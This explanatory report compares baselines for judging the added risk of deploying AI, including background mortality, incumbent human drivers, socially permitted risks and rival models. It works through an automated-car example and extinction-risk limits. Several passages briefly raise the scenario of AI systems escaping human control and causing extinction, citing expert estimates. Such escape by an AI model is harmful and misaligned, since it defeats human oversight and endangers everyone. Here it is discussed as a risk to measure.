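# Baselines for judging the added risk of AI deployment

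## What it means to measure added risk against a baseline

Added risk is the difference between the risk with an artificial intelligence (AI) system deployed and the risk in a stated comparison case, called the baseline. The companies that build AI systems and the regulators who oversee them need such a measure because requiring zero risk would keep almost every product off the market, including ladders and medicines, which both cause some deaths. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, treats some risk as inherent in every product and defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable".

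Any workable rule for deploying AI allows some harm. A common rule lets a system add only an "acceptable" amount of risk, and applying it requires a baseline from which to measure the addition. Candidates include the ordinary danger in a population, the risk from the person or machine the AI replaces, each individual's prior risk, the risks society already permits in other activities, and the risk other AI models already pose. Different baselines can lead to opposite judgments of the same system with the same accident record.

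### The basic terms

*Risk* is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. ISO/IEC use this definition, as do the EU's AI Act (*Article 3*, as published by the European Commission) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. There is little dispute about the definition, but more about what counts as a harm. ISO/IEC count injury to health and damage to property or the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) adds economic loss and allows that a failure to deliver a benefit can also be a harm, so that a regulator who keeps a safer car off the road does harm on that view.

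Risk is simple to calculate when death is the only harm counted. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, defines a person's yearly risk of death as the probability of an accident multiplied by the probability of dying in it. If a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash each year and 1 crash in 50 is fatal, the driver's yearly risk of death is 1 in 50,000, or 2 in 100,000.

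*Absolute risk* is the total risk, with no baseline subtracted. AI developers usually call added risk *marginal risk*, but the term has a wider and a narrower sense. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, use it for a difference from any baseline. Bengio and colleagues use it only for the risk that a model's release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies. Two people can therefore agree that a model's marginal risk is low but mean different things by it.

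*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. It's easy to confuse with added risk because both come from a before-and-after comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers compare residual risk with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, so they are comparing two versions of one system. Added risk compares the world that has the system with a world that lacks it. A chatbot's filters might remove 99% of its inherent risk, but the remaining 1% would all be added risk if nothing like the chatbot existed before, while a machine with a high residual risk might add none if it replaces something riskier.

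*Deployment* means putting a system into operational use. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm beyond which deployment is not allowed. A *deployment rule* specifies which risk to estimate, which threshold to compare it with, and what the company must do if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Usually, the company must add safeguards and estimate the risk again.

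### The two jobs of a baseline

In its simplest form a deployment rule fits on one line. Let R1 be the risk with the system in use, R0 the risk in the comparison case and T the threshold. Then:

deploy only if R1 − R0 ≤ T

An existing risk can enter on either side of this inequality, and it does different work on each.

On the left, the baseline R0 is the amount to subtract, and it is a claim about what would have happened without the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the "but-for" test from law: would the harm have occurred but for the model? Researchers can't observe the same period both with and without the system, so they use comparison groups. In an uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, people attempt a task with an AI model, and researchers compare their performance with a baseline such as internet access without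 AI. If 20% of the internet-only group succeeded and 25% of the AI group did, the model would have added five percentage points of success. Estimating the probability of actual harm from that result requires further assumptions about how many people would try and what would stop them. Subtraction makes most sense for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. For a danger that only AI could create, such as an AI system escaping human control, R0 is close to zero, so added risk is about equal to absolute risk.

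On the right, an existing risk helps to set T as a point of comparison, and is not subtracted from anything. Krewski's encyclopedia entry *Acceptable Risk* mentions the risk of being struck by lightning as a benchmark that helps people interpret very small risks.

The phrase "no more dangerous than" doesn't distinguish a risk that adds to an existing one from a risk that replaces it. Suppose a household robot kills one owner in a million each year, and lightning also kills one person in a million. The robot is no more dangerous than lightning, but its owner now faces both risks, for a total of two in a million. If the robot instead replaces an equally dangerous ladder, the owner's risk stays the same.

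The same risk can serve either as R0 or as a comparison for judging the size of an added risk. When a commuter hands the driving over to a machine, the risk of human driving is R0. When an automated delivery van joins a road where people go on driving exactly as before, the van's whole risk is added, and the human rate can only help to judge its size.

### Differences, ratios and units

The inequality uses a difference. Press reports and company documents often give a ratio instead, R1 divided by R0, as in "50% more" or "half as many". Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds should use differences, and point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and shark attacks killed 10, a 5% rise would mean 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and half a death more from shark attacks.

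Ratios are useful because they apply to drivers who cover different distances. If a car is 50% more dangerous per kilometre, it is 50% more dangerous over any fixed distance. The absolute difference in risk grows with the distance, so it is meaningful only when stated with its unit, such as per kilometre.

OPSS separates three quantities: the number of people at risk, the risk per unit of exposure, and each person's exposure. Multiplying the risk per unit by the exposure gives one person's risk over a period, and multiplying that by the number of people gives the expected harm to the population. A tiny risk per unit of exposure can therefore produce a large expected harm. For example, if 1 chatbot conversation in 100 million contributed to a death, a billion conversations a week would contribute to 10 deaths a week, or 520 a year.

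Industries measure risk in units that suit their machines. Aviation regulators work per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, as Koessler and colleagues note, and these figures cannot be compared directly. The phrase "one in a million" can also refer to different periods. Krewski reports it as a level that regulators have discussed for lifetime risk, while Koessler and colleagues report it as a limit that many regulators apply per year. Over a 78-year life, the yearly limit allows about 78 times as much risk as the lifetime level.

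The choice of unit can also hide a change in behaviour. If an automated car makes travel easier, people may travel further, so a lower risk per kilometre may not mean a lower risk per year.

### Individual and societal risk

*Individual risk* is the probability that a particular person, or an average member of some group, comes to harm. *Societal risk* covers both the expected total harm to the population and the chance that a single accident kills many people.

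TU Delft illustrates the gap between individual risk and total deaths with a car whose technical failures cause a death with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. A buyer may well accept that risk. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one in a century. If it sells 10 million, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which the public may find intolerable even though each buyer's risk is the same. An AI system that spreads quickly through a population can increase the expected toll in the same way without any change in its software.

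Some countries treat large single accidents separately. In the Dutch guideline for industrial plants, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less probable. The reasoning is that people fear one explosion that kills 1,000 people more than they fear 1,000 separate road deaths. A fleet of cars that runs on one program could in principle all fail at the same time, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time.

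An average individual risk describes everyone only if everyone faces about the same risk, which is not the case on the roads.

### One automated car, measured five ways

In an invented country, 8 million people each drive 15,000 km a year. For simplicity, every road death is a driver's. Careful drivers, who make up 62.5% of the total, die at a rate of 4 per billion kilometres. The other 37.5% are dangerous drivers, who die at a rate of 20 per billion kilometres. The average rate is 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 20 = 2.5 + 7.5 = 10 deaths per billion kilometres.

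A company now offers an automated car that causes 6 deaths per billion kilometres, regardless of who rides in it, and everyone switches. The country drives 120 billion kilometres a year, so yearly deaths fall from 1,200 to 720, a drop of 40%, but the effect is very different for the two groups.

| Drivers | Number | Deaths a year, driving themselves | Deaths a year, automated car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
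| Careful | 5 million | 300 | 450 | +150 |
| Dangerous | 3 million | 900 | 270 | −630 |
| All | 8 million | 1,200 | 720 | −480 |

The rate falls from 20 to 6 for a dangerous driver, a cut of 70%, and rises from 4 to 6 for a careful driver, an increase of 50%. Total deaths fall by 40%, but careful drivers, who make up 62.5% of the population, face a higher risk than before. A change that lowers total risk while raising the risk for some people is a *risk transfer*.

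At six deaths per billion kilometres, the car, driven 15,000 km a year, has a yearly risk of 9 in 100,000. The yearly risk is 15 in 100,000 for the average human driver, 6 for a careful driver and 30 for a dangerous one. Compared with the average human driver, the car's added risk is 9 − 15, or −6 in 100,000.

That result depends on people driving no further than before. If the comfort of the automated car led everyone to drive 25,000 km a year, its yearly risk would be 15 in 100,000, the same as the old human average. The car would still be 40% safer per kilometre, but the country would be back to 1,200 deaths a year.

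Now suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, based on the background rate of death in the population, and counts the car's whole risk against it, as if the alternative were not to drive at all. At 9 in 100,000, the car's risk is nine times the limit. To meet the limit, it could cause at most about 0.67 deaths per billion kilometres, one-fifteenth of the rate for human drivers. The careful drivers, at 6 in 100,000, already exceeded this limit before the car existed. By TU Delft's figures, a constant extra risk of 1 in 100,000 a year shortens an average life by about 11 days, and one of 10 in 100,000 by 117 days.

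The regulator gets a third answer by subtracting the baseline risk, R0, before applying the limit. For a careful driver, the added risk is 9 − 6, or 3 in 100,000, which is three times the limit rather than nine times. For a dangerous driver, it is 9 − 30, or −21 in 100,000, which is below any positive limit. The regulator has used the same limit throughout and changed only R0.

Risks that society already permits can also serve as a baseline, but the result depends heavily on which activity the regulator picks. TU Delft put the annual risk of driving a car at about 10 in 100,000, and that of living near a factory or a liquefied gas filling station at about 0.1 in 100,000. The automated car's risk is just under the figure for driving but ninety times the figure for living near a factory.

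Finally, suppose that a rival company's automated car is already on the road and causes 8 deaths per billion kilometres, or 12 in 100,000 a year. Against this baseline, the new car cuts risk by 25%, compared with 40% against human drivers. For careful drivers, changing the baseline turns an increase in risk into a decrease. A careful driver who has already switched to the rival car would go from 8 deaths per billion kilometres to 6 by switching again, so the new car counts as an improvement even though it is riskier for them than driving themselves. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to include other companies' models in the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers differ on this.

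Here are the results for the one car, at 15,000 km a year. Its own risk is 9 in 100,000 in every row.

| Baseline | Comparison figure, per 100,000 a year | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Population background risk | Limit of 1 | Fails, at nine times the limit |
| Incumbent risk (average human driver) | 15 | Passes, 40% lower |
| Individual-relative risk | 6 for careful drivers, 30 for dangerous ones | Fails for 62.5% of people (50% higher), passes for 37.5% (70% lower) |
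| Socially permitted risk (driving) | About 10 | Passes narrowly |
| Post-AI baseline (rival automated car) | 12 | Passes, 25% lower |

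## Population background risk

Accidents and disease kill a fairly steady share of any population each year. When US nuclear regulators needed round figures in the 1980s, they reckoned that accidents killed about 5 Americans in 10,000 each year and cancer about 2 in 1,000. Population background risk is danger of this ordinary kind. As a baseline, it serves to judge whether the risk that an AI system adds is small enough to ignore. The argument for using it has four premises:

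1. The members of a population already live with a danger of size B.
2. A deployment would add a danger that is a tiny share of B.
3. An addition that small makes no noticeable difference to anyone's prospects.
4. It is acceptable to impose a risk that makes no noticeable difference to anyone's prospects.

If all four hold, the deployment is acceptable. In this argument, the threshold T in R1 − R0 ≤ T is some fraction of B, such as 0.1%.

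Much of the appeal is practical. Death certificates give a good estimate of B, and a regulator who uses B doesn't have to put a price on the system's benefits. The claim about prospects is also plausible. Someone whose yearly chance of accidental death rises from 5 in 10,000 to 5.005 in 10,000 has no reason to move house or buy more insurance, and probably doesn't know their own risk to within ten times that increase.

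### Where the limits come from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, based its 1986 safety goals on this argument. The central aim, according to the NRC's history of the policy, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, is that a plant's neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". Two numerical objectives quantify this aim. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Using the round figures above, the limits are 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer.

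The commissioners chose 0.1% because they expected that people living or working near a plant would then have no special concern about it. They added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Many commenters from industry had wanted 1%. Other proposals of the time also started from ordinary danger, but their figures differed by up to a factor of 10,000. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, equal to the risks of routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. B can be calculated from mortality statistics, but someone still has to decide what share of it is too small to matter.

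A regulator also has to decide whose risk to average. The NRC's 1982 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and the final version cut the distance to ten miles. People 40 miles away would receive little radiation, so including them lowers the average and makes the plant look safer without reducing the risk to its neighbours. A regulator of chatbots would face the same decision, because averaging over all users could hide a high risk to the few who are in a mental health crisis.

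The European railway safety standard EN 50126 includes a rule called *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM). The rule starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children between 5 and 15, and puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year for developed countries. A new technical system may add at most 5% of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is the limit the hypothetical automated car exceeded. The 5% is based on the assumption that one person may depend on about 20 technical systems at once.

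A third rule treats a risk of one in a million as *de minimis*, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Korchevskiy reports in *The Safety Threshold* that the US Environmental Protection Agency considers a lifetime risk of that size negligible and risks of up to 100 in a million reasonable. Unlike the NRC and MEM limits, one in a million is a round number, not a percentage of a measured danger. Comparing it with B still helps to explain its appeal. At 2 in 1,000 a year, the chance of dying from cancer over a 78-year life is roughly 15%, and an extra one in a million raises that to 15.0001%.

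For new homes near industrial plants, the Netherlands instead limits the risk to one in a million per year. Researchers at TU Delft show that this limit equals 1% of the yearly risk that young men face in traffic, and estimate that lifelong exposure at this level shortens the average person's life by one day.

Here are the limits side by side, with the expected deaths if a billion people each faced a risk at the limit.

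| Rule | Existing risk, per year | Share allowed | Limit, per year | Deaths a year among a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 5 in 10 million | 500 |
| NRC, cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 in a million | 2,000 |
| MEM | 2 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Dutch limit near plants | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| One in a million per lifetime | None | None | About 1 in 78 million | About 13 |

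To apply the limit, an AI developer would estimate the yearly risk to a person who uses the product or lives near it, and hold the product back if the estimate exceeded the limit. Under MEM, a company could sell a household robot that killed no more than 1 in 100,000 owners each year. The NRC uses its goals more cautiously. Its staff use them to help judge whether regulations are adequate, but the 1986 policy rules them out as the sole basis for licensing a plant. The 1983 version also left out sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring that risk, and the same problem applies to deliberate misuse of an AI system.

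### Dangers that someone imposes

The argument is weakest where it infers that a risk is acceptable because nobody would notice it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never chose the risk, and defends itself by saying that these deaths disappear among the natural ones. About 60 million people die each year worldwide, so the industry adds less than 0.02% to the total. It would pass a test that allowed increases of up to 0.1%, yet hardly anyone would accept the defence, because the industry is inflicting these deaths and could stop, while nobody inflicts deaths from old age.

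A defender can reply that B was never meant as an excuse. It is only a ruler for telling which risks are too small to notice, and a ban on imposing any risk at all would forbid driving past a pedestrian. That is true, but it leaves open what makes the driving acceptable. A natural answer is that pedestrians also benefit from roads, and that answer has nothing to do with how many people die of other causes. The background argument has no place for benefits. A pointless gadget that kills 1 owner in 10 million passes the NRC's accident test, and a diagnostic system that kills 1 patient in 100,000 and saves 50 fails it. (The diagnostic system would pass if the regulator subtracted the deaths it prevents, but then a different baseline would be doing the work.)

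Kent makes a related point about physics experiments, which is that large benefits can show that a risk is worth taking but not that it is negligible. A risk's small size seems to justify, at most, giving it lower priority, since a regulator with limited staff may reasonably look at larger risks first.

### A background that neglect can raise

Because the limit is a share of B, a more dangerous society gets a looser limit. Suppose accidents kill 3 people in 10,000 each year in a prosperous town, and 12 in 10,000 in a poor one with bad housing and unsafe workplaces. A 0.1% rule that used local figures would allow an AI-controlled chemical plant to add 3 deaths per 10 million people each year in the prosperous town and 12 per 10 million in the poor one. Residents of the poor town would have to accept four times as much new risk only because landlords and employers had already failed to protect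 them.

The NRC's wording avoids this result within the United States by using the accident risk of the whole population. But the national figure can still rise for reasons that don't make radiation more tolerable. US statistics count most drug overdoses as accidents, so an overdose epidemic would increase the allowance for reactors. Korchevskiy suggests that baseline rates of disease can often serve as a benchmark for tolerable risk, which has the same problem. If pollution has raised the rate of lung disease in a city, the higher rate would allow more pollution.

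MEM resists the problem better than the other rules because it uses the lowest death rate of any age group. A company that offers one AI system in a hundred countries could go further and use the lowest rate found in any of them. Regulators could also fix B at the level of a well-protected population and refuse to raise it later. With these repairs, B becomes a chosen standard rather than a description of the danger that the people concerned actually live with, so the argument's opening premise gives less support to its conclusion.

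### Small risks, many users and many products

The NRC designed its objectives for a small number of neighbours. If 10,000 people live within a mile of a plant and each faces the maximum risk of 5 in 10 million a year, the plant kills one of them every 200 years on average. A chatbot with a billion users at the same individual risk would kill 500 people a year. At one in a million, it would kill 1,000 a year, even though no user's chance of dying would rise noticeably.

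In 1985 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the cancer objective limits only individual risk, not total deaths, even though it refers to a population, because it doesn't depend on how many people are affected. The committee's 1980 proposal had included limits on the total risk to society. It would have allowed at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours a plant generated, with a goal of fewer than 2. A similar limit for AI might allow a certain number of deaths per billion hours of use. The number of deaths allowed would still rise as people used the product more, so a regulator who wanted to limit the total would also need a fixed cap, which would require a company to make its product safer as it gained users.

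Benefits grow with the number of users too, and a product that kills 1,000 people a year may save many more. The death toll therefore doesn't prove that the product is unacceptable, but it does mean that a small risk to each person isn't enough to show that the product is acceptable.

Risk also accumulates across products. A person who uses a hundred products, each with a yearly risk of one in a million, faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which shortens the average person's life by 117 days. Each of the hundred companies could correctly state that its product shortens the user's life by about a day. The NRC could largely ignore this problem because few people live within a mile of more than one nuclear plant, but a single phone can hold dozens of AI applications.

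MEM allows for 20 systems, each adding up to 5%, so a child who faced all 20 at the limit would have double the original risk of death. A stricter approach would set one risk budget for all AI products together and divide it among them. With a total of 1 in 100,000 a year and a hundred products, each could add 1 in 10 million a year. The advisory committee endorsed the same idea within a single plant, where it thought no one issue should account for more than about 10% of an objective. Dividing a budget among competing companies is harder, because the regulator must guess how many products there will be and decide whether newcomers get a share from those already on the market.

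### Extinction and the asteroid test

Some AI researchers fear that future systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction adds as much to each person's risk of death as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fatal accident with a robot. Both risks are very small for any individual. If all 8 billion people owned the robot, the expected number of deaths would also be the same, at 8,000 a year. However, robot accidents would kill roughly that many people every year, while extinction would kill everyone at once and prevent any later generations.

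Physicists faced this problem around 1999. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to collide gold nuclei at very high energy, and some people worried that the collisions might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Most physicists thought this impossible on theoretical grounds. Two groups also argued from experience that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist. One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the experiment's ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which Kent likens to an American's yearly risk of death by shark attack.

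Kent multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the other group, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent doubts that the US government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and reasons that it should be at least as reluctant to approve one that risks everyone's life with the same number of expected deaths. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk equals it.

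To find a better limit, Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste, which required efforts to reduce risk until the yearly chance of serious harm fell below one in a million. A typical accident of this kind would kill about 5 people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, at 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then included future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives, or 10 million times the present population. Including them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

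Kent derived a limit on extinction risk from a rule for waste sites, where the people most at risk typically number between a few and a few hundred, by holding the expected number of deaths constant. That allows a facility 5 millionths of an expected death a year, a standard that no car, medicine or widely used chatbot could meet. Holding individual risk constant instead would give a limit of about one in a million for extinction, a billion times looser. Both methods extend existing policy consistently, and existing policy gives no basis for choosing between them. Still, most people would think extinction worse than scattered accidents that pose the same individual risk, so the looser limit looks hard to defend.

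Kent also considered a version of the background argument that applies to extinction, the "argument of dominant risk". On this view, a new artificial danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural dangers humanity already faces. An asteroid 10 km across has about a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth each year, and the impact might not kill everyone, so the yearly risk of extinction from this cause is perhaps 1 in a billion. An experiment passes the "asteroid test" if its own risk is lower. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed the test as a possible justification for their experiments.

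Kent reports that many thoughtful people find this test reasonable, but he disagrees. An unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, and it is not clear that asteroid impacts are unavoidable, since engineers are studying ways to deflect asteroids. The second objection is stronger for long-term policy, because if humanity learned to deflect every asteroid, the test would have to become stricter even though nothing about the experiment had changed.

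### How high the natural rate could be

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humanity has survived to bound the combined extinction risk from asteroids and all other natural threats, including undiscovered ones. If extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, which makes that rate unlikely but possible. Applying the same 10% threshold to the genus *Homo*, which goes back about 2 million years, lowers the bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

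Survivorship bias may distort this evidence, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record, even if it survived by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. If intelligence can arise early by chance, observers on a very dangerous planet would mostly belong to young species with short records, so a long record is still good evidence of safety. In their simplest model, the bias at most roughly doubles the bounds on extinction risk. It becomes severe only if a species needs a very long and nearly fixed time to develop science, which they find implausible.

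An NRC-style share of 0.1% would turn these ceilings into limits of 1 in 14 million, 1 in 87 million and 1 in 870 million a year. Even the strictest limit is probably too generous, because the true natural rate could be far below the ceiling. The ceilings also exclude human-made dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Including them would raise B and loosen the limit for AI, so the risks people have already created would allow more to be added. This is the same problem as in the poor town, but it affects all of humanity.

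### Expert estimates for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed limits of about this size. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he suggested that people would accept an extinction risk of around 1 in 100 million a year. Koch reports the same figure, with an asteroid as the comparison. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argued that if 1 in 10 million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

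The nuclear comparison is loose. Koch gives Russell's figure for a meltdown as 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10 million. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the actual US limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radiation. Russell's limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his figure for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more than 100 times as many people. The proposal is therefore lenient in terms of expected deaths, since a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction each year still means 80 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people.

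Current estimates of the risk far exceed even lenient limits. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported in "AISN #81" that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had given a personal estimate of extinction risk above 10% within a decade. A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 1%, which is some 150 times the loosest natural bound of 1 in 14,000. The next table compares this yearly risk with the proposed limits.

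| Proposed limit on extinction risk | Per year | Expected deaths a year at the limit | A 1% yearly risk exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the loosest natural bound | 1 in 14 million | About 570 | About 150,000 times |
| Russell's looser figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million times |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million times |
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 | 10 trillion times |

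The 1% a year comes from one person's judgment about an event with no precedent, spread evenly over ten years for convenience, although the danger probably lies mostly in the later years. Other public estimates cover different outcomes or periods. The 2025 article also quotes 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but for catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that such estimates typically cover the rest of the century. A 10% risk spread over 75 years is about 0.14% a year, roughly a seventh of the yearly rate that Hubinger's figure implies.

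Differences of that size hardly matter here. Hubinger's estimate would have to be at least about 150,000 times too high for the risk from AI as a whole to fall to 0.1% of the loosest natural bound. Some people do believe that extinction from AI is practically impossible, and they can argue that AI adds negligibly to natural risk, but anyone who gives the experts' figures even slight weight can't.

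The comparison does not carry over directly to a single deployment, because Hubinger's estimate covers every AI system that anyone might build in the next decade. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but this compares single products with a whole technology. A new version of a customer-service chatbot might add nothing to the total, while one system that can improve itself might account for most of it, so dividing 1% by the number of deployments would be wrong for both. A limit on extinction risk also has to cover all deployments together, because 1,000 systems a year, each at Russell's 1 in 100 million, would add up to 1 in 100,000.

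Growiec and Prettner weigh the risk against the benefits instead of against background risk. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for much faster economic growth. With realistic aversion to risk, the planner would spend a great deal to reduce the danger, and might give up the most powerful AI altogether if the danger could not be removed. The answer changes only if extra wealth can keep making people better off without limit. This approach accounts for the benefits that a background rule is criticized for ignoring, but it too concerns the technology as a whole.

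A company would find it very hard to show that an advanced system meets any of these limits. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, warns that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is alarmingly high in an argument meant to rule out global catastrophe. If a safety case for an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, it can support a limit of 1 in 100 million only if the probability of catastrophe given that mistake is below 1 in 100,000.

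## The risk of the person or system that the AI replaces

This baseline compares an AI system with the incumbent, the person or system that it replaces. In the inequality R1 − R0 ≤ T, R0 is the incumbent's risk and T is zero, so the AI system may be no riskier than the incumbent. Unlike a limit based on background risk, this comparison takes account of what a product is for, because the service stays the same and only the risk changes. If an automated bus is safer than the human drivers on its route, passengers get the same journey and fewer people die. Anyone who was content with the human drivers seems to have no grounds for refusing the automated bus.

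A stronger form of the argument is that refusing to deploy a safer system is itself a harm. If the system is ready and a regulator holds it back, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. It also saved more lives over 15 years in "nearly all conditions" that the researchers tried, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

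The argument depends on how early deployment affects later progress. In the invented country with 1,200 road deaths a year, suppose that a car 10% safer than the average driver is ready now, that one 90% safer will be ready in ten years, and that everyone switches to each car as soon as it is ready. The early car saves 120 lives a year, or 1,200 over the decade. After that, the better car saves 1,080 a year whether or not the early car was deployed. But if a few notorious crashes by the early car delay the better one, each year of delay means 960 more deaths, and a delay of 15 months cancels the whole gain.

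Such a delay is plausible. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But experience on the road might instead bring the better car sooner, in which case early deployment would save even more lives. The argument that delaying deployment leads to more deaths is strong against a regulator who waits for perfection, but much weaker as a case for accepting a car that is only just better than people.

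### GAMAB and the positive balance of risks

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to carry a total risk no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. The railway standard EN 50126 describes both GAMAB and the MEM rule.

"Globally" means that engineers add up all the hazards before comparing the new system with the existing one. A driverless metro has nobody in the cab to see a passenger fall onto the track, but it also removes the risk of a driver missing a red signal. Under GAMAB, a few more deaths from falls are acceptable if the railway prevents at least as many deaths from missed signals. The rule suits railways because they have comparable lines with long accident records. It also tightens over time, since engineers can judge each new line against the safer ones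 already built.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a similar rule in 2017. It held that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. GAMAB permits equal risk, while the German rule requires an improvement. Once the balance is positive, the commission did not count technically unavoidable residual risks against the technology. However, it forbade offsetting one victim against another, so lower total harm does not by itself justify shifting risk between road users.

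Neither rule specifies which human driver to use.

### Four human drivers

The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure and to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or angry. Teoh and colleagues point out that it describes how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. Other possible baselines are the sober and attentive driver, the careful and competent driver who would pass a driving test with credit, and the ordinary driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking.

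The average driver and the careful driver both seem to be reasonable baselines, but they support different conclusions. If robotaxis replace a cross-section of human driving, the crash rate they replace is the average one, drunk drivers included, so a robotaxi that beats the average will probably reduce total harm. Matching the careful driver shows that a robotaxi meets the standard that people themselves have to meet. The law does not excuse a sober driver's mistake on the grounds that drunk drivers make more of them, and it's hard to see why a manufacturer should get that excuse.

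The stricter baselines are hard to calculate. Police record which crashes involve alcohol, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive, so there is no reliable crash rate per mile for sober drivers. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, therefore tests its software in simulation against a model of a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict", but it cannot turn that model into a real-world crash rate. Waymo also says that no public data would allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, the people its cars most directly replace.

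Insurance records allow a comparison with newer cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that people driving the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Using the newer cars as the baseline is better and hardly changes Waymo's result, but a system with only 10% fewer claims than drivers overall would do worse than people driving the newer cars.

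### The human driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act needs both aims because a vehicle can meet the second without meeting the first. The invented car that causes 6 deaths per billion kilometres would cut the country's road deaths by 40%, but it would still be less safe than careful drivers, who cause 4.

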